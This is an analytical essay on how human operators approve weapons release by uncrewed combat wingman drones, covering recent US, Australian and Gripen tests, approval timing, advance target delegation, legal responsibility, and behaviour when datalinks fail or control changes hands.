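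The American tests used digital targets, which are simulated aircraft whose positions exist only in software. In Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), the air force's chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, says of the YFQ-44A's missile that "it was tracking the target", but declines to give further details. The missile's radar had nothing to detect, so the missile was presumably following simulated position updates. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the missile was inert, which usually means that it had no explosive warhead. The firing was good evidence that an order can travel from an operator to a wingman and produce a safe launch. It could not test identification, such as telling an enemy aircraft from an airliner, because the target was simulated.

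Before the YFQ-42A fired a missile from its internal bay over the China Lake range, captive flights checked that it executed "operator commands" precisely, according to an air force release quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). Per-target approval requires this precision, but it doesn't prevent the aircraft from carrying out a mistaken command.

Fighter pilots have begun to command these aircraft without firing any weapons. In the summer of 2026, both American types flew beside crewed fighters that did not control them. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that in early October an F-22 pilot gave a single YFQ-44A what the air force called "high-level tactical directives". The wingman's software turned these into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot therefore chose the tasks and left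 the flying to the wingman, but the air force did not say whether any of the tasks was a simulated attack that the pilot had to approve.

None of these accounts describes a fighter pilot approving a real aircraft as a target and a wingman then shooting it down. The Australian test came closest, but the approval came from the E-7A. The US Air Force demonstrated a launch in July and control from a fighter in October. It has ordered both aircraft into production but has not yet publicly shown launch and control from a fighter together.

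### The US Air Force's statement

The U.S. Air Force's release about the July firing, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, contains two statements that seem to conflict. The service promises that its wingmen "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the next paragraph, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's critical major weapons programmes, says the tests confirm that wingmen can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

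Both can be true if deciding and executing are separate steps. A person approves the engagement, and the software then carries out the sequence, including the weapons release, within limits that the person has set. Air Data News interprets the test this way, reporting that the aircraft ran the complete sequence after a human operator had authorized it. Anduril's account of the flight, which Trevithick quotes, also fits. The company's software took in a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired as instructed.

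The word "parameters" is ambiguous. Under per-target approval, the parameters might be the number of missiles, how close the wingman may get and the latest moment at which it may fire. They might equally be a map area, a period of time and a type of aircraft, which would make this approval in advance. A pilot who told a wingman to shoot down any enemy bomber inside a marked box for the next 20 minutes would also have made a decision and defined the parameters within which the wingman operated. The July firing looks like per-target approval, but the policy's wording would allow either arrangement.

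The statement leaves out other equally important details. It does not specify what the operator must see before consenting or how long consent remains valid. It uses both "operator" and "pilot", so the person could be in a fighter, in a radar aircraft or at a desk. It says the operator keeps command "at all times", which assumes the datalink never fails. It also does not say whether the software is built so that it cannot fire without a consent message, or whether it could and only air force policy prevents it. A later chief of staff could change such a policy without modifying the aircraft.

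### When the software gives the order

In the sequence above, software proposes and the pilot commands. Centaur, an AI agent that the German company Helsing trained for combat beyond visual range, came close to reversing this in Gripen E flights on 28 May and 3 June 2025. Saab had installed it in the aircraft under a contract from Sweden's defence procurement agency. According to Helsing (2025), once the pilot had switched Centaur on over the Baltic Sea, it used the aircraft's own sensors to plan its manoeuvres against another Gripen, flown by a human, and gave the pilot "fire commands". A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

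The pilot still had to act before a shot, so by the usual labels the human was in the loop. The shots must have been simulated, since the opponent was a crewed aircraft. But Centaur had chosen how to approach the opponent and where and when to shoot, and the pilot was prompted to fire while the aircraft was already manoeuvring for the shot.

A pilot in that position can add little on timing, which Centaur may well judge better. Helsing trained Centaur by reinforcement learning through self-play, in which an agent improves by fighting copies of itself in simulation, and says it can gain decades of virtual experience in as little as 24 hours. This training is well suited to learning when a missile is likely to hit, but much less suited to learning whether anyone should fire it. In self-play the other aircraft is the opponent by design, so an agent can become very good at these fights without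 ever meeting an airliner or a friendly fighter with a broken transponder.

The pilot's role should be to identify the target and give permission to fire, ideally before the fight begins. A pilot who has already approved the target can treat a fire command as advice on timing. Otherwise, the pilot has to judge the target's identity while the software is prompting a shot and any hesitation may lose the firing position. In that case, labelling the prompt "In range, not yet approved" instead of "fire command" would avoid suggesting that someone has already made the decision.

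### The time that approvals take

The two sides can get much closer while a pilot approves targets one at a time. If the pilot spends *t* seconds on each of *n* targets and the two sides approach each other at speed *v*, the distance between them shrinks by *v* × *n* × *t* by the time the last target is approved. For example, two groups of aircraft flying head-on at 300 m/s each close at 600 m/s. Eight approvals of five seconds each take 40 seconds, in which the groups come 24 km closer.

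| Seconds per approval | One target | Three targets | Eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 km | 3.6 km | 9.6 km |
| 5 | 3 km | 9 km | 24 km |
| 10 | 6 km | 18 km | 48 km |
| 15 | 9 km | 27 km | 72 km |

Yaylali gives the range of the Gökdoğan missile that the Kizilelma fired as more than 65 km, so 24 km is over a third of that figure. Eight targets is not an extreme case. The YFQ-44A can carry a weapon under each wing, so four of them could carry eight missiles. Trevithick (2026) notes in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that past proposals range from three to eight wingmen per fighter.

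Five seconds may also be too short for each decision. The West Point cadets in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues had seven or ten seconds to judge an aircraft from its shape alone, with nothing else to do. At ten seconds each, eight decisions take 80 seconds, which uses up 48 km.

The average loss is less than 24 km because the first wingman can fire after five seconds, while the pilot considers the second target, and only the eighth target waits the full 40 seconds. The average wait is 22.5 seconds, or 13.5 km. The pilot can also deal with the most dangerous target first. The wingmen can turn sideways while they wait, which roughly halves the closing speed and cuts the total loss to 12 km. Dividing the targets between two people also halves the total, which is another reason to let operators in a radar aircraft share the work.

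One solution is to approve several targets at once. If the display offers all eight with a single button and the pilot still takes five seconds, each target gets about 0.6 seconds of attention. That may be enough if the pilot has watched the same eight aircraft take off from an enemy base and fly towards the fighter for ten minutes, but not if two of them joined the group a moment ago. The formula counts only the time between the prompt and the answer, and much of a good decision can take place before the prompt appears.

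The US Air Force has not settled how to manage this workload. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once everything is connected. Cropsey wants the choice of what to shoot to become largely intuitive, and compared the ideal display with a phone, which is complex inside and simple to use. A pilot under attack needs a simple display, but designers usually simplify displays by removing information. If they remove the signs that a label might be wrong, the pilot can decide more easily but no longer has the information needed to question the label.

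### What makes consent more than a button press

A pilot's consent improves the choice of targets only if the pilot is more likely to refuse a wrong target than a right one. In the earlier example with 200 aircraft in the air, a classifier labelled 11.8 of them hostile on average, and 1.9 of those labels were wrong. If the wingman proposes all 11.8 as targets and the pilot approves everything, the approval step changes nothing, and 84% of the approved targets are right. A pilot who refuses one proposal in ten at random still gets 84% but shoots down fewer enemies. A pilot who refuses half of the wrong proposals and only 5% of the right ones raises the share to 91%.

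An air force could measure whether its pilots' approval is a real check on the software by giving them both correct and incorrect target proposals. Khachatryan's proposed tests, in which the software deliberately misclassifies a target, would supply the incorrect ones. The correct ones are needed because a pilot who refuses everything also catches every mistake. If a squadron's pilots approve both kinds at the same rate, their consent is a formality, regardless of policy.

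To do better than chance, a pilot needs information that the software has not used or has judged badly. This could be a camera picture, a controller's warning that an airliner has left its route, or the knowledge that a friendly formation is due back about now. It also helps if the display shows evidence against the label as well as for it. A pilot who sees "Radar matches enemy type, no IFF reply, first seen 20 seconds ago" has specific points to question, while one who sees only "hostile, 93%" will mostly agree.

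The most serious objection to per-target approval is that checking takes time. If pilots examine the evidence for every target, they lose much of the speed that the software was meant to provide, but if they skip it, they are trusting the software's label and might as well have approved it in advance. The objection is strong when every target needs the same amount of checking, but the amount usually varies. A track that several different sensors have followed from an enemy runway needs only a glance. Software could direct the pilot's time to the doubtful cases, provided that it can identify them. It will do this badly when it assigns high confidence to a wrong label, so the pilot should also be able to open the evidence for any target, including those with high confidence ratings.

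The pilot must also be able to withhold consent, so the wingman should not fire if the pilot does not answer. If the wingman fires unless the pilot objects within five seconds, the pilot has only a veto, and an attack will sometimes go ahead because a busy pilot was looking elsewhere. Jobe blurred this distinction in 2022 by speaking of a human "in or on the loop" and then describing a pilot who selects a track and orders the attack. Training matters too, because a pilot who hesitates over a real enemy may lose a wingman within a minute, while a wrong approval may come to light only after landing. Pilots will therefore tend to approve unless their commanders plainly accept some missed shots.

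### Who answers for a wrong consent

The legal duty to verify a target falls on those who plan or decide upon an attack. A pilot who approves a wingman's proposed attack has decided upon it, so the duty applies even though software made the suggestion. But how much the pilot could feasibly verify depends largely on what the cockpit displayed. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a pilot who honestly mistakes an airliner for a bomber is more likely to face a negligence inquiry than a war crimes trial. The pilot's state remains responsible for what its armed forces do.

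A pilot whose wingman shoots down an airliner bears most of the blame if the display offered a camera picture of it and the pilot had time to look but did not. If the signature library contained a wrong entry and the pilot saw only a red symbol, the pilot had little chance of noticing the error. Responsibility lies mainly with the people who tested the library, accepted the display and sent the aircraft into airspace that airliners were using. If the pilot selected an enemy fighter and the wingman mistook the airliner's track for the fighter's, the pilot never approved an attack on the airliner, and an inquiry should treat the launch as a system failure.

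After the Tornado shootdown, Central Command cleared the Patriot crew of negligence, and most of the factors that the British inquiry blamed were not the crew's choice. A pilot who takes a few seconds to approve a target displayed with the wrong symbol would be in a similar position. The US Air Force's promise that the decision belongs "exclusively" to the operator is reassuring about who is in control, but it would be unfair to conclude from it that the operator alone is to blame.

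Shared engagements make the question harder. If the MQ-28 in the Australian test had destroyed the wrong aircraft, the fighter crew would have identified the target and the E-7A operator would have approved the attack, but neither would have released the missile. Air forces already face a similar problem when a controller declares a track hostile and a pilot shoots it down. Because investigators cannot question a wingman's software as they would a controller, they would need a record of what the software reported, what the display showed when the operator consented and how old that information was.

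## Approving targets in advance

A fighter pilot who approves eight targets one by one, at five seconds each, lets the enemy come 24 km closer. Pre-delegated approval avoids this delay because a person approves a description of what the wingman may attack before it has found anything. The wingman's software then compares each aircraft it meets with that description.

Suppose a commander expects bombers from the north and sends four uncrewed wingmen to wait for them. The order sets five conditions, each of which guards against a different mistake. The wingmen may attack only two types of enemy bomber, inside a box 50 km on each side, between 14:00 and 14:30, with no more than four missiles in total, and only if two independent kinds of evidence support the identification.

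| Condition | In the example | What can happen if it is too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Two types of bomber | The wingmen attack aircraft that merely resemble the target |
| Area | A box 50 km on each side | They follow a target into airspace that airliners use |
| Time window | 30 minutes | The approval outlasts the knowledge behind it |
| Number of weapons | Four missiles | One error leads to a whole series of launches |
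| Identification | Two independent kinds of evidence | One faulty sensor reading is enough for a launch |
| Withdrawal | Lapses at 14:30, or earlier if the commander cancels | The wingmen keep attacking after the commander's plans change |

The limit on weapons caps the damage from a repeated error, though it does not make any single shot more likely to be right. If a wrong entry in the signature library makes the wingmen mistake friendly transports for bombers, they can fire at most four missiles at the transports. This works only if the wingmen share the count. If each of the four wingmen carries two missiles and counts only its own shots toward the limit, together they can fire all eight. Limiting each wingman to one missile would solve this even when they cannot communicate.

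The required confidence is the hardest condition to set. As in the earlier example of 200 aircraft, a classifier can be 99% accurate and one in six of its "hostile" labels can still be wrong when few aircraft are hostile. A threshold of "95% confident" therefore means little unless engineers have tested the software in similar traffic. An order that requires particular evidence, such as a radar match and an unbroken track from an enemy airfield, is easier for a commander to understand and for investigators to check.

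A commander who withdraws an approval has to decide what should happen to missiles already in the air. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on air and missile defence defines two orders to stop for ground-based units. "Cease engagement" ends the firing sequence but lets missiles in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires crews to stop missiles in flight if they can. A pilot commanding wingmen would need a separate control for each order.

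Hurley, an F-15 instructor pilot in the US Air Force, adds in *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (2026) that orders to a machine must not contradict each other or leave out conditions. People resolve such problems by asking or using common sense. If the bomber box overlaps a strip along a border where another order forbids attacks, a human crew would probably call the controller. Software needs a rule, and the safest is to follow the more restrictive order.

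### Categories that air forces already use

Air defence crews have long worked with approvals that cover a category of target. The simplest are the weapons control orders "hold", "tight" and "free". The Joint Chiefs describe "tight", which limits crews to identified hostile targets, as the normal status. Commanders set the status for a given area and time, and can set different statuses for different weapons. They may also create small "weapons free" zones around important government sites while the surrounding airspace stays under "tight" or "hold".

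A wingman's freedom under "weapons tight" would depend on who may declare a track hostile. If only people may do so, someone has to judge every target before the wingman can fire. But if the wingman's own software may also do so, the wingman can find, label and attack aircraft under the same order without a person approving the target.

Another obstacle is that US forces generally pass on the weapons control status by voice and text chat, not over the tactical data link, according to the Joint Chiefs' 2017 text. A fighter pilot who hears that the status has changed to "hold" stops shooting, but for an uncrewed wingman someone has to turn the call into a message that its software can process. Until that message arrives, the wingman follows the old status. The Joint Chiefs issued a newer edition in 2023, so the practice may have changed.

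US doctrine also delegates more authority for some targets than for others. The lowest-level short-range units may engage cruise missiles and uncrewed aircraft, but authority to engage enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or higher, and a missile battery normally has to request permission for each aircraft it tracks. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) recommends delegating air defence authority to the lowest practical level. Where identification is difficult, however, the lowest level that may approve an engagement could be the control and reporting centre, a ground radar unit that directs fighters and missile batteries, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations*. Letting wingmen attack any cruise missile in an area would fit this pattern, but letting them attack any aircraft they classify as hostile would give software an authority that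 commanders normally withhold from a missile crew.

Engagement zones mainly assign responsibility for engaging targets. That responsibility normally rests with surface-to-air missiles in a missile engagement zone and with fighters in a fighter engagement zone. A joint engagement zone uses both at once. The Joint Chiefs consider it appropriate only when commanders have high confidence in the shared air picture and can keep the missiles from targeting friendly fighters. Uncrewed wingmen would need the same protection from the missiles. A wingman inside a fighter engagement zone would still need approval to fire, because the zone does not make every aircraft in it a target.

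Kill boxes do something similar for attacks on ground targets. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces them to the late 1970s, when planners in South Korea and West Germany divided the map into a grid to coordinate aircraft and artillery. The Air Land Sea Application Center, a US military body that writes joint procedures, later distinguished blue boxes from purple ones. Aircraft in a blue box could attack ground targets without further coordination with the headquarters that set up the box, while purple boxes combined air attacks with other fire. Pilots in a blue box still have to find and identify a lawful target.

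The history of kill boxes suggests that putting such measures into a wingman's software could go wrong. Fillman and DeFore report that the 2014 and 2018 manuals contained instructions that US command systems could not carry out digitally. The writers of the original manual had assumed that engineers would add the new terms to the software, and nobody noticed the mistake until 2020. Even after tests in 2021, staff had to track by hand which boxes were open. In past large operations, headquarters updated the airspace order up to 12 times a day, so a wingman that loads the order before take-off could soon be using an outdated version.

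The closest precedent in the air is the fighter sweep, which NATO's *AJP-3.3* defines as a mission to seek out and destroy enemy aircraft or targets of opportunity in an allotted area. Commanders have always trusted human pilots with orders this broad, and they expect pilots to notice when an order no longer makes sense, for instance when they hear over the radio that a damaged friendly aircraft is coming home by an unusual route. Hurley argues that delegating to a wingman's software is therefore different from delegating to a human wingman, who shares the flight leader's picture of the situation and can reason about right and wrong.

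### From one track to any fighter

Orders to a wingman can be arranged by how much they leave to the software.

| Order | What the person has chosen | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Attack this track when in range" | One aircraft | When to fire |
| "Attack any of these four" | Four individual aircraft | Which of them to attack, in what order and when |
| "Attack these four and any fighter that joins them" | Four aircraft and a description | Which newcomers count as targets |
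| "Attack any fighter in this area for an hour" | A type, a place and a period | Which aircraft are targets at all |

The software begins to select targets when an order covers an aircraft that the person giving it could not have pointed to at the time. If a wingman with two missiles may attack any of four aircraft, its software chooses which two to shoot at, but a person has already decided that all four are targets. If a fifth aircraft joins them and the order covers newcomers, only the software decides that the fifth is a target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons separates semi-autonomous from autonomous systems at roughly the same point.

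A narrow order can become a broad one without anyone changing it. Suppose the wingman loses the approved track for 30 seconds. By then, an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second could be anywhere within 9 km of its last position, an area of about 250 square km. If the software picks up a similar aircraft there and attacks it, "attack this track" has in effect become "attack a fighter near here". Hurley suggests that the operator may need to confirm that the wingman has found the same aircraft again. This sensible safeguard should apply to lists of four as well.

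The scale shows who selects the target, not how likely a mistake is. "Attack any fighter in this area" may be fairly safe over an empty sea with no friendly aircraft, while "attack this track" is dangerous if the pilot has misidentified it. The safety of the broader order, though, depends on the sea staying empty.

### When the situation changes

A simple model shows roughly how quickly an approval can become outdated. Suppose the box contains only enemy aircraft when the commander approves the attack, and other aircraft, such as airliners or returning friendly fighters, then enter at random at a rate *r* per unit of area and time. If the box has area *A*, an average of *rAT* aircraft enter over a time *T*, and the chance that at least one enters is 1 − exp(−*rAT*).

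At a rate of 0.05 entries per 1,000 square km per hour, the 2,500 square km box from the bomber example would average 0.125 entries per hour. The table also gives results for airspace ten times as busy. The rates are illustrative, not measurements from any real operation.

| Time window | Chance of at least one entry | In airspace ten times as busy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2% | 19% |
| 30 minutes | 6% | 46% |
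| 1 hour | 12% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 22% | 92% |

A newcomer to the box is attacked only if the wingman's software misidentifies it as a target. If that happens 1% of the time, the chance of at least one such mistake in the two-hour case falls from 22% to about 0.25%, or one in 400. For an air force that gave 100 such approvals during a war, the chance of at least one mistake would again be 22%.

The 1% error rate probably understates the real risk, because aircraft that turn up unexpectedly are more likely than others to be lost or damaged, or to have a faulty transponder like the Tornado that the Patriot crew shot down in 2003. A classifier that is right about 99% of ordinary traffic may do much worse with these aircraft. Aircraft can also arrive in groups, as when a formation returns early, but the model treats each arrival as independent.

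Commanders can reduce the risk by shrinking the box, but by less than the formula suggests. Cutting each side from 50 km to 25 km reduces the area by three quarters, and the average number of entries in the model falls by the same proportion. But real aircraft enter by crossing the boundary, whose length is only halved, so the true reduction is probably closer to half.

Shorter time windows help only if someone checks the box again before renewing the approval. Over two hours, twelve consecutive ten-minute approvals leave the same 22% chance that another aircraft enters as a single approval does, but a person can look before each renewal and notice the newcomer. NATO's airspace doctrine includes a "time slot", which restricts certain activities for a set period and ends automatically. Permission for a wingman to fire should lapse in the same way, so that a forgotten approval leads to a missed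 shot instead of an unwanted one.

### Is the extra risk worth taking?

Speed is the most common argument for pre-delegation. SETA's *Next in Aerial Autonomous Weapons*, a 2025 commentary from a Turkish think tank, cites reports that AI tools have produced battle plans about 400 times faster than people. Faster planning does not help a pilot check a target faster, but it does make human approval a larger share of the total delay. The benefit of removing that delay depends on the situation. There is little reason not to take a few seconds to ask a person before firing at one bomber that radars have tracked for 20 minutes. But if a dozen cruise missiles appear without warning, those seconds may decide whether any get through.

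A similar argument is that a pilot with several wingmen and many targets may run out of attention while missiles remain. The US Air Force has begun to study this problem. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes collaborative combat aircraft from concept to combat readiness* (2026) describes a two-against-two exercise beyond visual range in which an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two XQ-58s under autonomous control. Its main purpose was to learn how much work the pilot could handle while managing the uncrewed aircraft, and the testers recommended changes to how the cockpit displays the autonomous system's planned actions. Better displays and a second operator could relieve some of the pilot's workload without giving the software more authority.

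Jamming is a stronger argument for advance approval, because no display can help if the request for approval never reaches the pilot. A commander who approves a defined set of targets before jamming starts can still use the wingmen after it starts. NATO's airspace doctrine similarly states that controlling air traffic by agreed areas and times is less vulnerable to electromagnetic attack than control that depends on radar and continuous communication.

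Jamming that blocks a request for approval also blocks a cancellation. A commander who approves targets in advance because the link may fail must assume that nobody will be able to withdraw the approval early. The area, target class and time window must therefore be acceptable even if the approval can't be cancelled. This is a good test for any advance approval, and an order like "any fighter in this area for an hour" would often fail it.

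Supporters can also argue that people may consider an approval more carefully when they give it in advance. Hurley describes how planners work with legal experts to write rules of engagement. A planning staff has hours to study intelligence, civilian air routes and the mistakes a classifier is likely to make, while a pilot may have five seconds. The staff will usually set better limits, but it cannot see what the pilot sees when the target appears. An air force can therefore let planners decide which types of target a wingman may propose and leave the final approval to a person in the air. Hurley favours this kind of division. For example, planners might let a wingman contribute sensor data to an identification but reserve the hostile declaration and the clearance to fire for people.

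The other main objection is that target classes can be too broad. "Fighter" is convenient for a commander, but it also covers friendly and neutral fighters, and both sides may fly the same type. One reply is to use classes with few lookalikes, such as ballistic missiles, whose speed and path are unlike those of any airliner. This reply is convincing for those targets if the software defines the class more narrowly than Patriot defined anti-radiation missiles in 2003.

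Some officers worry more about where a series of small steps could lead than about any single order. In Aerospace America's *Global Panel Addresses Tough Questions as Collaborative AI-Enabled Aircraft Programs Advance*, Lieutenant Colonel David Dunwoody, a Canadian military adviser on AI, predicted that people would slowly give AI "more and more control" over decades. Andrew van Timmeren of Anduril answered that the tests were still "very scripted" and that the slippery slope was a long way off. This does not really answer Dunwoody, who was talking about what happens after the technology works. Going from approving "these four" to approving "any fighter" may also require little new engineering. Once a wingman can identify aircraft well enough to propose targets, its maker has already built much of what it needs to select them, and the main remaining barrier is the rule that a person must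 approve each one.

### What officials and manufacturers say they will permit

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger helps manage uncrewed wingmen at the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. According to Aerospace America, he says autonomy can help identify threats and recommend attacks, but operators still confirm that a target is hostile and authorize the weapons release. Taken literally, this rules out approving "any fighter in this area for an hour" in advance, because nobody can confirm that an aircraft is hostile before it appears. Major Trent McMullen, who leads related flight tests in Florida, said the test teams require AI agents to ask permission even before simulated shots.

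Other American statements are less restrictive. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* promises that a human keeps authority over weapons release "throughout development and testing", but that promise does not cover wartime. In 2022 Major General Scott Jobe ruled out a robot that would "just start shooting at things", but DefenseScoop also quotes Jobe as expecting human control of attacks "for the foreseeable future" and approval from a nearby cockpit "at least early on". The air force's July 2026 phrase, "within pilot-defined parameters", is just as open to interpretation. Borger's description is the most specific, but it is one officer's account of current practice.

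Manufacturers mostly describe what their aircraft can do and let their customers decide what the aircraft are permitted to do. According to SETA, Anduril says that its YFQ-44A can carry out an entire mission plan independently, including weapons targeting. Jason Levin, an Anduril vice president, describes the operator as "on the loop". That phrase could describe either a person watching a wingman attack pre-approved targets or a person approving each shot by a wingman that otherwise flies the mission by itself.

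Airbus, too, explains its wingmen's autonomy more clearly than their use of weapons. *Autonomy meets intelligent teamwork* says that the wingmen will carry out missions "largely autonomously" after a pilot or ground operator gives the order and while that person supervises. The software's listed missions include precision strike and the destruction of air defences, but Airbus does not specify whether the supervisor has to approve each target or only has the chance to intervene. The software can also connect to other companies' automatic target recognition, so a customer could add much of what a wingman needs to select its own targets.

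## When the link fails or control changes hands

Two small surveillance drones flew together at the Berlin air show in June 2026 using Airbus's MARS software, which the company also plans to install in its armed wingmen. Airbus says in its account of the flights that for all critical decisions "the operator must provide the final authorisation". This is firmer than the company's statements about supervision, and "critical decisions" presumably include firing a missile. But an operator can authorize a shot only while messages can reach the wingman, and Airbus does not say what the aircraft would do without contact.

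### Getting an approval to the wingman

A wingman must distinguish genuine approvals from forged ones. Encryption alone is not enough, because an enemy could record a genuine message and retransmit it later without being able to read it. Engineers add a code that only authorized terminals can produce, along with a message number and an expiry time, so that the wingman rejects repeated or late messages. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires safeguards that match the harm unauthorized interference could cause. Authentication identifies the terminal that sent the approval but cannot show whether the person using it looked at the target.

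Messages are delayed mainly because they wait for a turn on a shared network, pass through relays or need resending. Distance adds almost nothing, since a radio signal covers 40 km in about 0.13 milliseconds. A two-second delay hardly matters for an approval, because a target flying at 300 metres per second moves only 600 metres in that time. It matters more for a cancellation, since one sent a second before the missile leaves would arrive a second after.

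Terrain and the curve of the Earth can block the signal. Over flat ground, two antennas at heights *h*₁ and *h*₂ in metres can communicate up to about 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) km apart. The limit is about 450 km between a fighter at 10,000 metres and a wingman at 100 metres, and about 54 km between the same wingman and a ground station with a 10-metre mast. A ridge can block either link at a much shorter range. A satellite link avoids most of these obstacles. The Aviationist's *F-35 Lightning II Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Autonomy Testing* (May 2026) reported that a pilot in an F-35 on the ground had commanded an airborne MQ-20 through low-orbit satellites.

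Jamming becomes more effective as the wingman approaches the enemy. If the pilot and the jammer both transmit in all directions, the strength of the jamming relative to the pilot's signal is proportional to (*p*/*j*)², where *p* is the wingman's distance from the pilot and *j* its distance from the jammer. Suppose the wingman is 40 km ahead of the fighter and 80 km from the jammer, then flies another 40 km forward while the fighter holds its position. The pilot's signal falls to a quarter and the jamming quadruples, so the jamming becomes 16 times stronger relative to the signal.

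The fighter is still 120 km from the jammer. If both aircraft transmit at equal power, the signal-to-jamming ratio is nine times better for the wingman's messages to the fighter than for the pilot's messages to the wingman. The pilot may therefore see a picture of the target and a request for approval but be unable to answer.

Sometimes the pilot will not want to answer. Shephard's *Future of contested battlespace points to directional communications* warns that stealth fighters could expose themselves by using older datalinks. Transmitting at lower power makes a fighter harder to find, but *Advanced Data Links*, in the Australian defence magazine ADBR, points out that it also makes jamming easier. F-35s deal with this by exchanging data through narrow beams. But a beam has to point at the other aircraft, which is difficult if a wingman has lost contact and changed course.

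Another solution is to have several communication routes. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *RTX's BBN demonstrates self-healing tactical communications system for contested environments* describes equipment that switches automatically between satellites, tactical radios and commercial networks. This makes a complete loss of contact less likely, but an approval that takes a longer route may arrive after the situation has changed.

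### What a wingman can do without contact

Flying safely without a link is the easier problem. Cantwell (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*, reports that Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the US Air Force's fighter programmes, separates flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, from mission autonomy, which carries out its tactics and tasks. In a December 2020 test, an XQ-58, the airframe that Airbus uses for its Valkyrie, carried equipment to translate between the datalinks of an F-22 and an F-35. Shephard's *USAF makes strides in stealthy connectivity, hypersonics and use of AI* reports that connectivity failed after take-off, but the drone still flew semi-autonomously with the fighters. The fault was probably in the translation equipment, not the drone's control link, and the test did not involve an attack.

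For weapons, designers have four main choices. The third is available only if the pilot approved a target before the link failed.

| Choice | Cost in military effect | Cost in human control |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and return | Jamming alone removes the wingman's sensors and missiles from the fight | None over weapons |
| Hold fire and continue | The wingman can still sense, jam or act as a decoy, but may be lost without firing | None over weapons, but nobody can redirect the aircraft |
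| Complete the approved attack | Small | Nobody can cancel |
| Act under conditions set earlier | Smallest | The software selects the target, and nobody can cancel |

Returning home is also dangerous, because a silent wingman with a faulty transponder would look to friendly air defences much as the British Tornado did in 2003. Every nearby missile crew needs to know its return route. Continuing for a few minutes before turning back, perhaps while climbing to regain contact, adds little risk if the wingman is not over the enemy's defences.

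Whether wingmen should hold fire or complete an approved attack when the link fails depends on how often pilots change their minds. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots would cancel one approval in 50 before release, and the link fails during one approved attack in five. Out of 1,000 approved attacks, 200 would lose the link. If the wingmen completed them all, they would carry out four attacks that a pilot wanted to stop. If they held fire, they would prevent those four but abandon 196 that the pilots still wanted. The real figures are probably less favourable to completing the attack, since pilots are most likely to change their minds in confused fights, when links are also most likely to fail.

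A commander might accept that risk over an empty sea but not near an airliner route. Any approval should expire soon and cover only the aircraft that the wingman has tracked continuously, because enemy fighters can scatter in seconds. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether it may search for them one by one.

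The fourth choice carries the risks of any approval given in advance. If the conditions apply only once contact is lost, an enemy can also give the wingman more freedom to fire by jamming the link. A commander can avoid this added risk by applying the same conditions with or without a link.

Weapons used in the war in Ukraine already follow the last two approaches. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the targets, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal. Russia's V2U, an attack drone designed to work without radio control, can reportedly select and attack targets by itself. Jamming has given armed forces a reason to build such weapons. But these are one-way drones used against ground targets, whereas a wingman flies alongside friendly fighters.

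### The missing American rule

In 2012 the US Department of Defense required that, if communications failed or degraded, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The rule allowed a wingman to complete an approved attack but not to look for new targets.

The 2023 directive replaced that policy and does not contain the sentence. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits, the directive requires it to end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. A wingman that has lost contact can only end the engagement. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) likewise describes monitoring software that can switch an aircraft to a fallback mode or return control to a person. If the link has failed, only the fallback mode is available.

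Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the new directive does not radically alter the old policy, and the directive's definitions mostly support this for lost links. A semi-autonomous weapon may still engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and a particular model of aircraft is too broad to count as such a group. A wingman that chose its own targets when the link failed would have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need senior approval before development and again before fielding. But engineers no longer have an explicit lost-link rule to test against. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the White House had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, so the wording may have changed.

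### Handing a wingman over

A wingman may have several commanders in one flight. American officials told Cantwell's panel that wingmen may take off from different bases and meet the fighters in the air. In that case, a ground operator would launch the wingman and pass control to the lead fighter. If that fighter runs low on fuel, its pilot might pass control to another fighter or to an airborne command aircraft such as the E-7A, and a ground operator might take it back for landing.

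The authority to task the aircraft and the authority to approve its attacks can be transferred separately. NATO's standard for drone control, STANAG 4586, already separates payload control from flight control. Australia has tried keeping both authorities with the E-7A. Kadidal's *Ghost Bat works with Wedgetail to destroy airborne target* describes a demonstration before the live shot of December 2025 in which one operator aboard an E-7A took "control" of two MQ-28s. In the live shot, the F/A-18F crew found the target, but the E-7A operator kept what Boeing calls "custodianship" of the MQ-28 and approved the attack.

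If release authority does move, a safe handover could begin with the lead pilot offering the wingman to a second pilot, whose computer checks that it has the same tracks and orders. Once the second pilot accepts, the wingman records that pilot as the only person who may approve an attack, raises a counter from, say, 4 to 5, and reports the change to both fighters. It then rejects any approval numbered 4. Nobody can approve a new attack during the second or two this takes, which is better than letting both pilots do so.

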